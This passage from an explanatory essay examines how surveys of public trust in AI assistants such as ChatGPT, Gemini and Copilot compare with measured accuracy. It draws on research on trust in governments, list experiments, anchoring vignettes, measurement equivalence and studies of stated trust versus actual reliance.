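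The headline scores count all these people as not trusting the brand. The Reuters Institute also published net trust, the share who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it. Subtracting net trust from trust gives the share who distrust the brand, and from the two shares we can calculate how opinion divides among people who took a side.

| Brand | Trust | Net trust | Distrust | Took no side | Trust, among those who took a side |
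|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 29% | +12 | 17% | 54% | 63% |
| Gemini | 18% | +7 | 11% | 71% | 62% |
| Copilot | 12% | +5 | 7% | 81% | 63% |
| Meta AI | 12% | −4 | 16% | 72% | 43% |

More than twice as many people trust ChatGPT as trust Copilot. But among people who say they either trust or distrust each assistant, the same share trust ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini. ChatGPT's lead therefore comes almost entirely from more people having an opinion of it. As many people trust Meta AI as trust Copilot, but more people distrust Meta AI than trust it.

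Net trust doesn't solve the problem, because a brand that more people trust than distrust gains net trust just by becoming better known. If 46% of people took a side on Copilot, as they did on ChatGPT, and opinion split in the same proportions as it does now, Copilot's net score would rise from +5 to +12.

The last column is also limited, because the 19% who took a side on Copilot are probably more likely than other people to have used it, and others might judge it differently once they tried it. The headline score is still the right measure of how many people trust ChatGPT, but it is a bad measure of which assistant people think is best.

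### Brand trust and the news test

The 2025 survey nearly coincided with the EBU's test of news answers, so readers can compare public trust in the four brands tested with their performance. The two right-hand columns show the share of each assistant's answers with a significant fault of any kind and the share with a significant factual error.

| Brand | People who trust it | Answers with any significant issue | Answers with a factual accuracy issue |
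|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 29% | 36% | 20% |
| Gemini | 18% | 76% | 14% |
| Copilot | 12% | 37% | 18% |
| Perplexity | under 10% | 30% | 16% |

If trust tracked reliability, the brands would come in the same order on both. Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two orders agree, from +1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of brands and d is the difference between a brand's two ranks. From most to least trusted, the order is ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Perplexity. Their ranks for having the fewest issues of any kind are 2, 4, 3 and 1. The differences are −1, −2, 0 and 3, their squares add up to 14, and

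ρ = 1 − 6 × 14 / (4 × 15) = −0.4

On factual accuracy alone, the ranks are 4, 1, 3 and 2. The squared rank differences again add up to 14, so the correlation is still −0.4, even though Gemini has moved from last place to first.

This correlation of −0.4 is weak evidence that people trust the worse assistants more, because it compares only four brands. Four brands can be ranked in 24 orders, and nine of those give a correlation of −0.4 or lower, so we would see a result at least this negative 37.5% of the time if trust had nothing to do with reliability. Even a perfect match would occur by chance one time in 24.

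The order of the brands on factual accuracy is also uncertain. Each assistant gave roughly 680 answers to the core questions, so the two-point gaps between adjacent brands could easily be due to chance. On trust, Perplexity probably comes last because few people had heard of it, and the other three are level once we leave out people with no opinion. The survey also measured trust in each brand in general, while the test covered only news. A person who uses Copilot to draft emails may have good reason to trust it, however well or badly it answers questions about the news.

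The public did not trust these four brands in the order of their overall performance on this test. Gemini came second on trust but had by far the most answers with significant issues, while Perplexity came last on trust but had the fewest. To estimate how strongly trust and reliability are related, a researcher would need many more assistants, or repeated tests and surveys of the same few.

Both rankings may be out of date for the models of late 2026. OpenAI and Google have replaced the models that the journalists tested, and in February 2026 a Gemini model came first in the daily news test by Suzgun and colleagues. Public opinion has also changed. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* found that seven of the ten leading AI brands lost net trust in the US over the year, while Gemini gained six points. eMarketer's *Consumers’ preference for AI tools diversifies, shrinking ChatGPT’s lead*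 describes a YouGov survey of US adults who had used generative AI in the past 30 days. Between February and July 2026, the share who preferred Gemini rose by 6.8 points to 18.2%, while the share who preferred ChatGPT, which still led, fell by 5.9 points to 33.7%. Respondents considered those two the most accurate, followed by Claude.

Gemini may have gained trust because people noticed better answers. It also became more popular during 2026, and a brand with more admirers than critics gains net trust as more people become familiar with it. We can't separate these explanations by looking at one brand's rise.

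### The errors people notice

Haner (2026), in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, reports that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots at least sometimes see information they think is inaccurate. Because 65% of adults never get news this way, the 57% is a share of about a third of adults, not of the whole population.

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,000 US adults who used at least one of nine AI systems every month. Several of the researchers worked at Meta, which makes one of those systems. The researchers asked how often, in the past 30 days, people had "received responses from generative AI chatbots that were false or inaccurate". In response, 19% said never, 27% rarely, 34% sometimes, 13% quite often and 6% very often, so about 53% reported receiving such responses at least sometimes. The same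 people gave chatbot responses a slightly higher average rating for being accurate (3.39) than for being trustworthy (3.14), which suggests that they distinguished between the two.

The two surveys agree fairly well, given that they were more than a year apart and asked about different uses. But we can't convert either result into an error rate. One person may say "sometimes" to mean one answer in five, while another means one in fifty. The number of errors people notice also depends on how much they use the assistant. Suppose an assistant is wrong 10% of the time and users notice a quarter of its errors, so they notice errors in 2.5% of answers. Someone who gets 20 answers a month has a 60% chance of noticing no errors. Someone who gets 200 will notice five on average, and has less than a 1% chance of noticing none. Their survey responses would differ greatly, even though the assistant is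 equally reliable for both.

The errors people notice are also a biased sample of all errors. In late May 2025, anyone who followed the news could see that an answer naming Francis as pope was wrong. Very few people would notice if a chatbot gave India's share of the world's merchant sailors as 10% instead of 7%. People are more likely to catch errors on subjects they know, but they presumably ask most about subjects they don't. Checking does not remove the bias if people check only answers that look wrong. When Warren and colleagues asked whether people skip fact-checking "unless the information seems obviously false", the average response was close to the middle of the scale, so many users probably skip it at least some of the time when nothing looks obviously false.

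People can also misjudge which answers are wrong. For example, a user who believes a common myth may count a correct answer as an error. Pew's question covers information that people think is inaccurate, and a survey can't measure more than that without checking the answers. According to Plainspoke, 29% of those who get news from chatbots find it easy to tell what is true, while 36% find it difficult and 34% are not sure. By contrast, 95% of users surveyed by Warren and colleagues were at least "somewhat confident" that they could evaluate a chatbot's accuracy. But four of the five options on that scale expressed some degree of confidence, and the most common choice was "moderately confident".

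This bias can distort people's sense of progress. If users notice 80% of an assistant's obvious errors and 10% of its subtle ones, a new model that removes most of the obvious errors could seem to have improved more than it has.

| Per 100 answers | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | All errors | Errors users notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 12 | 8 | 20 | 10.4 |
| New model | 2 | 8 | 10 | 2.4 |

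Total errors have halved, but the errors that users notice have fallen by more than three quarters. A user who judged by experience would greatly overestimate the improvement and might stop looking for the subtle errors that remain. If a company instead fixed mainly subtle errors, users would hardly notice the improvement, and a few memorable blunders could keep their trust low.

A survey could avoid much of this bias by asking about the last answer a person received, whether or not anything seemed wrong with it. In an experiment by Warren and colleagues, 5,151 US chatbot users rated how accurate they thought a sample reply was. If a pollster asked the same question about each respondent's most recent answer and collected the text of the conversation, experts could check all the answers, including wrong ones that respondents hadn't suspected.

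## What do surveys of trust in governments teach about such comparisons?

For decades, political scientists have compared surveys of how much people trust their governments with independent ratings of how well those governments perform, and they have often seen how such comparisons can mislead. Most of this research covered established democracies, such as the Nordic countries. *Trust in Government Redux* (Norris, 2022) extended it to about 80 societies, including China, Iran and Russia.

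### Four kinds of judgement

For Norris, the value of trust in a government depends on whether the government is trustworthy, by which she means competent, honest and impartial. Societies fall into four types, depending on whether people trust their government and whether it deserves that trust. Stoker, Jennings and Norris sorted 58 societies into these types in *Is a Crisis of Trust Necessarily a Bad Thing?*, and the table includes some of their examples.

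| | Trustworthy government | Untrustworthy government |
|---|---|---|
| **People trust it** | Skeptical trust (Norway, Sweden) | Credulous trust (China, Bangladesh, Russia) |
| **People don't trust it** | Cynical mistrust | Skeptical mistrust (Iraq, Mexico, Peru) |

Credulous trust is a form of overtrust, and cynical mistrust is a form of undertrust. The United States, Australia and France fall near the line between skeptical trust and cynical mistrust.

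The word "skeptical" describes how people reach a judgement as well as whether it is right. *In Praise of Skepticism* (Norris, 2022) defines a skeptical judgement as an informed prediction based on a government's past performance and the safeguards against dishonesty. But a country's place in the table shows only whether trust matches performance. A Norwegian who trusts parliament because her parents did counts as a skeptical truster, even if she would trust it however badly it behaved. She is like Dana, who expected every assistant to be right 90% of the time and happened to use one that was.

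### Norris's test

Norris took her data on trust from the European Values Survey and the World Values Survey of 2017–2021. She combined people's trust in the government, parliament, political parties and the civil service into an index from 0 to 100, and averaged it for each country.

She measured the quality of government with six World Bank indices, a summary of the six, and an index of liberal democracy from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project that collects experts' ratings of political institutions. She then split the countries into open and closed societies, according to whether they scored above or below average on a V-Dem index of free expression and alternative sources of information, and calculated how closely trust and quality of government were related across the countries in each group.

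| Measure of government | Correlation with trust, 43 open societies | Correlation with trust, 35 closed societies |
|---|---|---|
| Government effectiveness | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| Control of corruption | 0.58 | −0.01 |
| Rule of law | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| Voice and accountability | 0.52 | −0.60 |
| Regulatory quality | 0.51 | −0.14 |
| Political stability | 0.40 | −0.06 |
| Summary of the six | 0.56 | −0.15 |
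| Liberal democracy (V-Dem) | 0.37 | −0.64 |

In open societies, people trusted better governments more on every measure. The correlation between trust and government effectiveness was 0.59, so differences in effectiveness account for about 35% of the differences in trust between these countries.

In closed societies, trust had no significant relationship with the World Bank's summary index, and it was higher in more autocratic states. Norris writes that none of the six World Bank indices was significantly related to trust in these societies, but she reports a strong negative correlation for voice and accountability, so this is true of only five. The correlations between trust and the summary index in the two groups (0.56 and −0.15) differ by too much to put down to chance, at least if we treat each country as a separate piece of evidence.

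Norris also expected education to help people judge their governments. Among 31 open societies with more educated populations, the correlation between trust and the summary index rose to 0.78. Among nine with less educated populations, it was −0.95. That second result doesn't fit her explanation well, because if people couldn't tell good government from bad, the correlation should be near zero. But with only nine countries, a few unusual ones can change the correlation greatly.

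These correlations show whether trust tracks performance, but not whether people trust their government the right amount. To call a country's trust credulous, a researcher has to decide how much trust a given quality of government deserves, and there is no natural way to convert a World Bank score into points on the trust index. A badly governed country with a trust score of 55 shows credulous trust if the line between trust and mistrust is set at 50, but skeptical mistrust if it is set at 60.

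### Why do people in autocracies report more trust?

One of the three explanations Norris considers is that people in these countries really prefer strong rulers. After a war or an economic collapse, they may care more about order and growth than about free elections. Norris doubts that this is the full explanation, because people seem to want much the same things from government everywhere. In ten closed societies, including Iran, Vietnam and Zimbabwe, people trusted parliament more if they thought it was competent, impartial and free of corruption, and competence mattered most. But this evidence doesn't rule out a difference in preferences, because two people who both value competence may judge it differently, one by economic growth and the other by fair courts.

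Another explanation is self-censorship. People may tell an interviewer that they trust the government because they fear punishment if they don't. Robinson and Tannenberg (2018), in *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, estimated that this inflated support for the Chinese regime by 16 to 22 percentage points. *Making the List* (2022) also found that people in China overreported their trust, but that a majority still trusted the central government.

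*In Search of Self-Censorship* reports that in many autocracies, people skip questions about the regime no more often than people in democracies do, which suggests the problem is smaller in many places. However, frightened people might answer falsely instead of skipping the question, because claiming to trust the government may well be safer than refusing to answer.

The third explanation is one-sided information. State media praise the government and censors silence its critics, so people may sincerely trust a government they would distrust if they knew more. Norris thinks both this and self-censorship probably play a part.

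Sincere preferences are hard to separate from the effects of propaganda. *In Government We Trust* (Huang, Intawan and Nicholson) used a test designed to measure automatic attitudes, which people have less chance to censor. It found that the Chinese public had automatic trust in government, unrelated to the trust people reported. Automatic trust was higher among educated people and city dwellers. This suggests that some of the trust is real, but schooling could have instilled it, so the finding is consistent with both sincere preference and propaganda.

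The information explanation is the most relevant to AI assistants. If it is right, we should expect trust in assistants to track their reliability only where people can find out about errors.

### Problems with the benchmark

Norris describes her measures of government as objective, but they rely heavily on experts' ratings, and experts can share the public's mistakes. In an open society, both may read the same newspapers and rate the government lower after the same scandal, even if corruption is no worse there than elsewhere. In a closed society, experts can use foreign reports that citizens never see. Part of the difference between open and closed societies could come from whether citizens and experts share sources, rather than from how accurate citizens are.

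The choice of benchmark also reflects a view of what governments are for. Stoker and colleagues think many countries would probably be classified differently if researchers used policy results, such as economic growth, instead of the World Bank indices. Assistants' rankings can depend on the benchmark too, and Gemini moved from last place to first in the EBU's news test when only factual errors counted.

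A 2023 review of Norris's book, also titled *In Praise of Skepticism*, criticizes the word "credulous" because it suggests that people are too eager to believe, when they may simply have no other information. The review also criticizes the split into open and closed societies because it discards most of the information in the underlying index. Norris's closed group includes Brazil and Mexico as well as China, and it would be surprising if trust worked the same way in all three.

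The split also creates a statistical problem, because nearly all the closed societies score poorly on quality of government, with Singapore the main exception. When a measure varies little, its correlations with other measures tend to shrink. This may partly explain the near-zero results, but it can't explain why trust was higher in more autocratic states.

Reliability is easier to measure for assistants than for governments, because researchers can check many of an assistant's answers against known facts. They still need expert judgement for open questions. When journalists grade an assistant's account of a political dispute, a gap between their grade and the public's trust could come from the journalists' standards as well as from the public's mistakes.

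### Fear of answering honestly

A list experiment lets people answer a sensitive question without revealing their answer. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. One group reads three harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle", and reports how many are true, but not which ones. The other group does the same with those three statements plus "I trust the national government".

Suppose the average count is 1.30 in the group with three statements and 1.85 in the group with four. Because people were assigned at random, the harmless statements should add the same amount to both averages, so the difference of 0.55 means that about 55% of people trust the government. If 75% say they trust it when asked directly, self-censorship accounts for about 20 points of that 75%.

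*Hidden Topics* (2026), which applies the method to language models instead of people, states the method's two assumptions. Adding the sensitive statement must not change people's answers to the others, and people must report the total honestly. The method also fails to protect people who distrust the government and for whom none of the harmless statements is true, because an honest count of zero reveals their distrust. Researchers therefore try to choose harmless statements so that few people would accept all of them or reject all of them.

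List experiments need very large samples. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, used one to estimate how many paid participants on Prolific had ever used AI to help complete a study. The estimate was 14.2%, compared with 11.3% who said yes when asked directly, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

About 500 people answered the direct question, and the 95% confidence interval was 5.6 points wide. About 2,000 took part in the list experiment, but its interval was 9.0 points wide. The list experiment would have needed about 5,200 people, ten times as many as the direct question, to match its precision.

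Anonymity also removes only one source of error. Sehgal and colleagues examined the ChatGPT histories of 408 participants who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and found that 68% had used it on at least one study. About 63% of the people surveyed were weekly users. If they behaved like the 408, about 43% of the whole survey sample had used AI on a study (0.63 × 68%), three times the list experiment's estimate. The 408 may not be typical, because they had submitted about 1,750 studies each and so had many chances to use AI. But some people surveyed had probably forgotten using AI once or twice, or didn't think it counted, and a list experiment can't correct for that.

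Fear probably distorts surveys of trust in assistants much less than surveys about governments, because few people risk anything by calling ChatGPT unreliable. It is more likely to affect answers about how people use assistants. *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)* (2024) reports a survey of 180 users in which 62% said they had hidden their use of a language model from someone. A list experiment may therefore be more useful to an employer asking staff whether they check an assistant's work before handing it in than to a pollster asking about trust.

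Self-censorship can distort rankings of countries by trust when its extent varies between them. If people everywhere overstated their trust by 15 points, the ranking would stay the same, but it could reverse if they overstated it by 5 points in one country and 25 in another. Robinson and Tannenberg warn that this can happen in comparisons between democracies and autocracies.

### Different uses of the same scale

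Honest respondents can also use the same scale differently. Some tend to agree with any statement, and some prefer the ends of a scale to the middle. People's standards differ too. In an example from *A Hard Test of Individual Heterogeneity in Response Scale Usage*, an economy that a Yemeni considers moderate may look like destitution to a Kuwaiti.

The results can be badly misleading. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) quotes the economist Amartya Sen on health in India. The people of Kerala live longest and have the highest literacy, but report by far the most illness. People in Bihar, where medical facilities are poor, report very little. For the same diseases, Americans report even more illness than Keralans. Anyone who relied on these reports would conclude that Bihar was the healthiest of the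 three.

This problem applies fully to surveys about AI, and it can distort comparisons between countries if speakers of different languages usually mean different things by "a fair amount" of trust. Survey designers can reduce the effect of habitual agreement by mixing statements such as "this assistant is usually right" with ones such as "this assistant is often wrong", but this doesn't correct for differences in respondents' standards.

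### Anchoring vignettes

King and colleagues proposed measuring people's standards directly. Respondents rate themselves, then use the same scale to rate several imaginary people described in short passages called anchoring vignettes. Because everyone reads the same descriptions, differences in the ratings of the imaginary people show differences in how respondents use the scale.

In 2002, researchers asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. Mexican voters had recently removed the ruling party in a free election, and nothing similar had happened in China. Yet the Chinese respondents reported having more say than the Mexican respondents.

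The vignettes described five people without clean drinking water, ranging from Alison, whose neighbours were about to elect a candidate who had promised to fix the problem, to Moses, who couldn't vote, thought nobody in government cared, and "suffers in silence". When King and colleagues measured each person's answer against that person's own ratings of the vignettes, the order of the two countries reversed. About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own influence below that of Moses.

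For an AI assistant, a vignette could state the error rate:

> Maria asks an AI assistant about her medicines. Pharmacists checked 100 of its answers to questions like hers, and 20 were wrong. How much can Maria trust the assistant to answer her next question correctly: not at all, not much, a fair amount or a great deal?

In other versions, the number of wrong answers would be 40 or 5. The survey would also ask, "How much can you trust ChatGPT to answer your next question about medicines correctly?" with the same four options. Here are the answers of two imaginary respondents, Hana and Ivo.

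| | Hana | Ivo |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant with 40 wrong answers in 100 | Not much | A fair amount |
| Assistant with 20 wrong answers in 100 | A fair amount | A great deal |
| Assistant with 5 wrong answers in 100 | A great deal | A great deal |
| ChatGPT | A fair amount | A fair amount |

Hana and Ivo appear to trust ChatGPT equally, but Hana rates it the same as an assistant that is right 80% of the time, and Ivo rates it the same as one that is right 60% of the time. To compare many people, King and colleagues replace each person's answer with its position among their ratings of the vignettes. Three vignettes give seven positions, from 1 (below the worst assistant) to 7 (above the best). Hana's answer becomes a 4 and Ivo's a 2.

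Unlike the original answers, the recoded answers also give a rough idea of how accurate each person expects ChatGPT to be. If ChatGPT is right 80% of the time on such questions, Hana's trust is about right and Ivo's is too low. The match is only approximate because each option covers a range. Ties also lose information. If Ivo had said he trusted ChatGPT "a great deal", we would know only that he placed it somewhere around the two better assistants. A scale with more points would help.

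The method requires two assumptions. The first, which King and colleagues call response consistency, is that people apply the same standards to the vignettes as to their own case. Ivo might break this assumption by forgiving errors in an assistant he likes. The second, vignette equivalence, is that everyone understands the vignettes the same way. Stating an error rate helps, though people who find percentages difficult may read "20 wrong answers in 100" as simply "some mistakes".

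Vignettes make a survey longer, but King and colleagues' statistical model lets researchers give them to only some respondents. That could suit a pollster who has asked the same trust question for years and wants to know what the answers mean. Researchers designing a new survey can more simply ask people how many of 100 answers from an assistant they expect to be correct. Political scientists can't use an equivalent question, because nobody can count how many of 100 acts of government were correct.

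### Measurement equivalence

Many surveys measure trust with several questions and combine the answers. To compare the combined scores between countries, researchers need to know that the questions work in the same way in each one. This is measurement equivalence, and they usually test it in three stages. The model behind the test treats each answer as

answer = starting point + slope × trust + random error

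where "trust" is the underlying attitude that the questions are supposed to measure.

**Configural equivalence** means that answers to the same groups of questions correlate in every country. It would fail if people in one country took "reliable" to mean that an assistant is always available, so that their answers about reliability correlated with their answers about speed instead of accuracy.

**Metric equivalence** means that the slopes are also the same. A given increase in trust then raises the answers by the same amount in every country, so researchers can compare relationships across countries, such as whether frequent users trust assistants more.

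**Scalar equivalence** means the starting points are the same as well. People with equal trust then give the same answers on average, so researchers can compare average trust between countries.

Suppose people's actual trust runs from 0 to 10 and they report it on a scale from 1 to 5. The average answer is 1 + 0.3 × trust in one country and 2 + 0.3 × trust in another. If actual trust is 5 in both, the average answers are 2.5 and 3.5, so the second country wrongly appears more trusting. Metric equivalence holds because the slopes are equal, but scalar equivalence fails because the intercepts differ.

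To run the test, researchers fit a statistical model to all the countries, then force the slopes to be equal, and then the starting points. If this makes the model fit the data much worse, equivalence fails. A common limit is a drop of 0.01 in the comparative fit index, a measure of fit. In *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey on military AI in nine countries, the index fell by 0.002 when the researchers made the slopes equal and by 0.015 when they did the same for the starting points.

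Researchers have tested only a few of the scales used in surveys about AI. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) developed a 22-question scale of trust in systems such as ChatGPT and tested it in China and the United States. *Measurement invariance of the artificial intelligence attitude scale (AIAS-4)* (Talik, Talik and Grassini, 2025) examined a scale of general attitudes to AI in three countries.

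| Study | What the scale measures | Countries | Configural | Metric | Scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Trust in generative AI | China, US | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Talik and colleagues | Attitude to AI | Poland, UK, US | Yes | Partly | No |
| *Beyond Killer Robots* | Support for military AI | Nine countries | Yes | Yes | No |

The result for *Beyond Killer Robots* applies to the version of its scale that treats support as a single attitude. None of the three scales met the full standard for comparing averages between countries. The scale by Sun and colleagues came closest, and it is the only one that measures trust in anything like an assistant. They made the comparison possible by letting some questions have different starting points (intercepts) in China and the US, which is a standard remedy if enough of the other questions work the same way in both countries.

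Failing the test for scalar equivalence doesn't always make much difference to how countries rank. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (Yang and Ma, 2026) reanalysed a survey of trust in scientists that covered 69,534 people in 68 countries and regions, and the survey failed the test. Yang and Ma tried to correct for this with alignment, a method that estimates each country's average while allowing for some differences in how the questions work. It succeeded for only two of the four aspects of trustworthiness in the survey, benevolence and openness. When they ranked the countries on the corrected scores, 62 of the 68 changed position, by a median of three places and at most 15.

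However, most of this movement came from dropping the other two aspects, not from the correction. When Yang and Ma dropped them without making the correction, 62 countries also changed position, again by a median of three places. The correction then moved 36 countries, by a median of one place. In this case, the choice of what to include in "trustworthiness" changed the ranking more than correcting for how people in different countries used the questions.

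According to Yang and Ma, some researchers think comparisons can be valid without full equivalence, while others warn that a lack of equivalence can distort averages, rankings and relationships in ways that look just like real differences. A reasonable compromise is to trust large differences between countries more than small ones, and to ignore gaps of a few places in a ranking.

This test compares answers to several questions about the same attitude, so it doesn't work with a single question such as "How much do you trust ChatGPT?" Many polls on AI assistants ask only one question about trust. Their designers can use anchoring vignettes or add more questions.

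### Vague objects of trust

Norris's index combines trust in the government, parliament, parties and the civil service. Someone who trusts the government and the civil service completely, but parliament and parties not at all, gets the same score as someone who half-trusts all four. The review of her book makes the related point that competence, integrity and impartiality are qualities of political leaders, while the original idea of political trust concerned a country's basic institutions and values.

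This pitfall is at least as serious for AI. Sun and colleagues distinguish trust in infrastructure (such as the internet and cloud services), in devices and in applications, and they argue that trust in one can carry over to another. A person who says they trust "AI" may be thinking of a phone that has always worked. The 47-country study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne combined seven questions into its trust scale, including whether people would rely on information from an AI system and whether they would share information about themselves with one. Testing the system's accuracy helps show whether people can rely on its information, but not whether it protects their privacy.

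Survey questions should name the product, the subject and what the person is trusting the product to do. This would answer O'Neill's complaint about polls that ask whether people trust "doctors". But researchers couldn't compare the results with older surveys that asked about AI in general.

### From country averages to individuals

The closest parallel to Norris's work in research on AI is *Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025), which compared each country's average trust in AI, taken from the 47-country study, with its score on a democracy index from 0 to 10. A country that scored five points higher on democracy had, on average, trust about 0.9 points lower on a seven-point scale. Adjusting for differences in age, education, income and knowledge of AI shrank the gap to about 0.2 points, which was no longer statistically significant.

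Kiss and Rosa-García suggest that people used to opaque decisions from their governments may more readily accept such decisions from machines, but their data can't show this. The study used 11 explanatory measures for only 47 countries, so it can't reliably separate the effect of democracy from other national differences. If scalar equivalence fails for the trust questions, as it did fully or partly for the other AI scales, some of the gap may not be a difference in trust. The online samples may also represent the public better in some countries than in others.

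We also don't know whether the more trusting countries trust AI too much, because the study had no measure of how accurate the systems were in each country. Norris had an independent, though imperfect, measure of government performance for every country. A similar study of assistants would have to test them in each country's main languages.

Even with such tests, it would be a mistake to draw conclusions about individuals from country averages alone. This is often called the ecological fallacy. Norris's results include an example. Across closed societies, experts' ratings of how well a government controlled corruption had no relationship with average trust. From that alone, we might conclude that people in these countries don't care about corruption. But when she compared individuals in closed societies, those who thought the state authorities were corrupt trusted the government less. (The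 two results also use different measures, since one relies on experts' ratings and the other on people's own perceptions.)

The same thing could happen with assistants. In an invented example, two countries each have two assistants, each used by half the population.

| | Assistant's accuracy | Accuracy its users expect |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1, assistant A | 90% | 70% |
| Country 1, assistant B | 80% | 80% |
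| **Country 1, average** | **85%** | **75%** |
| Country 2, assistant A | 70% | 50% |
| Country 2, assistant B | 60% | 60% |
| **Country 2, average** | **65%** | **55%** |

Average accuracy and average trust are both 20 points higher in Country 1 than in Country 2, so trust tracks reliability perfectly across countries. But within each country, people trust the less accurate assistant more. A researcher who had only the averages would wrongly conclude that people recognise accurate assistants.

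To avoid this, a survey needs to record which assistant each person uses, in what language and for what subject, so that researchers can match each respondent to a separate accuracy figure. They can then use a multilevel model to estimate how trust relates to accuracy among people in the same country, separately from how the two relate across countries.

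## Do people rely on assistants as much as they say they trust them?

Pollsters can ask thousands of people in a week how much they trust an assistant, but whether it helps or harms those people depends on what they do with its answers. Most studies find some relationship between stated trust and reliance, but it is too weak for pollsters to estimate one from the other.

### How researchers validate a trust scale

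The Trust in Automation Scale, which Jian and colleagues published in 2000, is one of the most widely used questionnaires. People rate 12 statements about a system, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive", from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). McGrath and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, tested whether the scale works for AI.

In each of two studies, 270 Americans read a short description of an AI system, such as a self-driving car or a virtual assistant that helps people choose a phone plan. In the first study, half read about a system that performed well and half about one that performed badly. The second study instead varied the system's integrity, meaning whether it operated fairly and in line with the user's goals. People gave the better systems much higher trust scores, by 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations.

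McGrath and colleagues then made a short version from three of the statements, which cover whether people feel confident in the assistant, consider it reliable and think they can trust it. In two further studies, its scores also fell when the assistant performed badly or lacked integrity, although none of the three statements mentions integrity. A low score therefore doesn't always mean people expect wrong answers.

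A useful trust scale should also predict what people do. McGrath and colleagues measured participants' intention to rely on a system by asking how much they agreed with statements such as "I would follow the system's recommendation." In the third study, people who scored one standard deviation higher on the short trust scale scored 0.75 standard deviations higher on intention, after adjusting for age, general willingness to trust machines and other factors. The figure for the long trust scale was 0.83.

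That is a strong relationship, but these studies measured people's intentions, not whether they followed a recommendation. Participants read about a system, then rated their trust and their intentions one after the other on seven-point scales. Someone who has just given "I can trust the AI assistant" a 6 will probably give "I would follow the system's recommendation" a similar score, if only to be consistent. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that social pressure or practical difficulty can stop people from acting on their intentions, and call for studies of actual behaviour.

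A single score may also not be enough to measure trust. McGrath and colleagues found that the 12 statements formed two groups, roughly trust and distrust, though this may only reflect the negative wording of some statements. *To trust or distrust AI* (2025) also found two factors in a questionnaire designed to measure one, and argues that trust and distrust are separate attitudes. If so, a person could find an assistant impressive and also suspect it of deception, and an average of the two would predict their behavior poorly.

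### Intentions and actual use

Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, compared people's stated preferences for using AI with their actual use of it. They gave 498 US adults four short tasks each, such as adding 27 and 56 or finding a spelling mistake, with a chatbot directly below the answer box. A separate sample of people read the tasks and said whether they would prefer to do them on their own or with an AI model's help.

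| | Said they would prefer to use AI | Used AI |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 33% | 47% |
| Easier versions | 20% | 38% |
| Harder versions | 46% | 57% |

For five of the tasks, an average of 2.3% of people said they would want AI, but 21% to 54% of those who did the tasks used it.

One group of people stated their preferences and another did the tasks, so these results show that stated preferences underestimate use across a population, but they don't show that any particular person misjudged their own behaviour. The design may also exaggerate the gap, since a chatbot that is already open is more tempting than one people have to imagine. Yu and colleagues counted anyone who typed at least one prompt as having used AI, including some who were only curious or wanted to double-check their own answer.

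Greater trust probably doesn't explain the extra use, because few people need help adding 27 and 56. People may have used AI to save time. In a second study, people expected AI to save about 56 seconds per task, but it saved only 7.5 seconds, which could be due to chance. On the easier versions, using AI took 10 seconds longer. Habit also seems to matter. In a third study, people who had been told to use AI on the first two tasks chose it for 44.5% of the next ones, compared with 27.7% for people who had done the first two themselves.

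### Following the advice

A few studies have compared trust with measures closer to following an assistant's advice than to consulting it. In *PaperTrail* (2026), people worked with a language model's answers to questions about research papers, and the researchers treated fewer edits as a sign of greater reliance. With an ordinary interface, people who trusted the model more tended to edit less, and the correlation between trust and reliance was 0.57. With an interface that showed the evidence for each claim, there was no significant correlation. The evidence may have given people a better basis for editing than their general opinion of the model. But finding a significant correlation in only one group doesn't establish that the correlations differ between the groups.

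*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they agreed with its recommendations. Self-reports account for about 18% of the variation in agreement (0.425²). Raees and Papangelis suggest that trust is a broad impression of a system, while people decide case by case whether to rely on it, which could explain why the correlation is not higher.

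However, the same paper reports negative correlations, from −0.17 to −0.35, within each of its three groups, which saw different kinds of explanation or none. The overall correlation can be positive only if the groups differed enormously in both self-reported reliance and agreement, so one set of signs may be a mistake. If both sets are right, people who said they relied on the system more tended to follow it less than others who had seen the same version.

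Whether people follow advice also depends on how sure they are of their own answer. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, an assistant argued for the wrong answer to four questions in a row, and participants learned of the error each time. They rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7. But on a fifth question, which they had felt unsure about from the start, it still persuaded them 61% of the time. In another experiment, where participants had been confident of their answer to the last question, a similarly unhelpful assistant persuaded them 21% of the time. People who consider an adviser unreliable may still prefer its answer to their own guess. Elsewhere in these experiments, people mostly gave higher ratings to the assistants they followed more.

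### Trusting the teacher but asking the chatbot

In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students for at least an hour each. The students compared human and AI explanations of electrical engineering problems and talked about where they went for help.

The students trusted teaching assistants and instructors more than AI, but often avoided asking them for fear of being judged or looking incompetent. One didn't want to bother them. The students thought AI made things up and reasoned poorly, yet they used it a lot. One called it "terrible at math" but said it was the only option when stuck at 2 a.m. Another knew it made mistakes but liked being able to check its answers "privately without anyone judging me", and admitted to using it more than was probably wise.

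Pal and colleagues conclude that trust depends on how competent a source seems, while reliance depends on access and social downsides, and that the two may operate independently. Their study of eight students, recruited through class forums and referrals, shows that people can trust one source and use another, but the sample is far too small to show how common this is or that trust has no effect on reliance.

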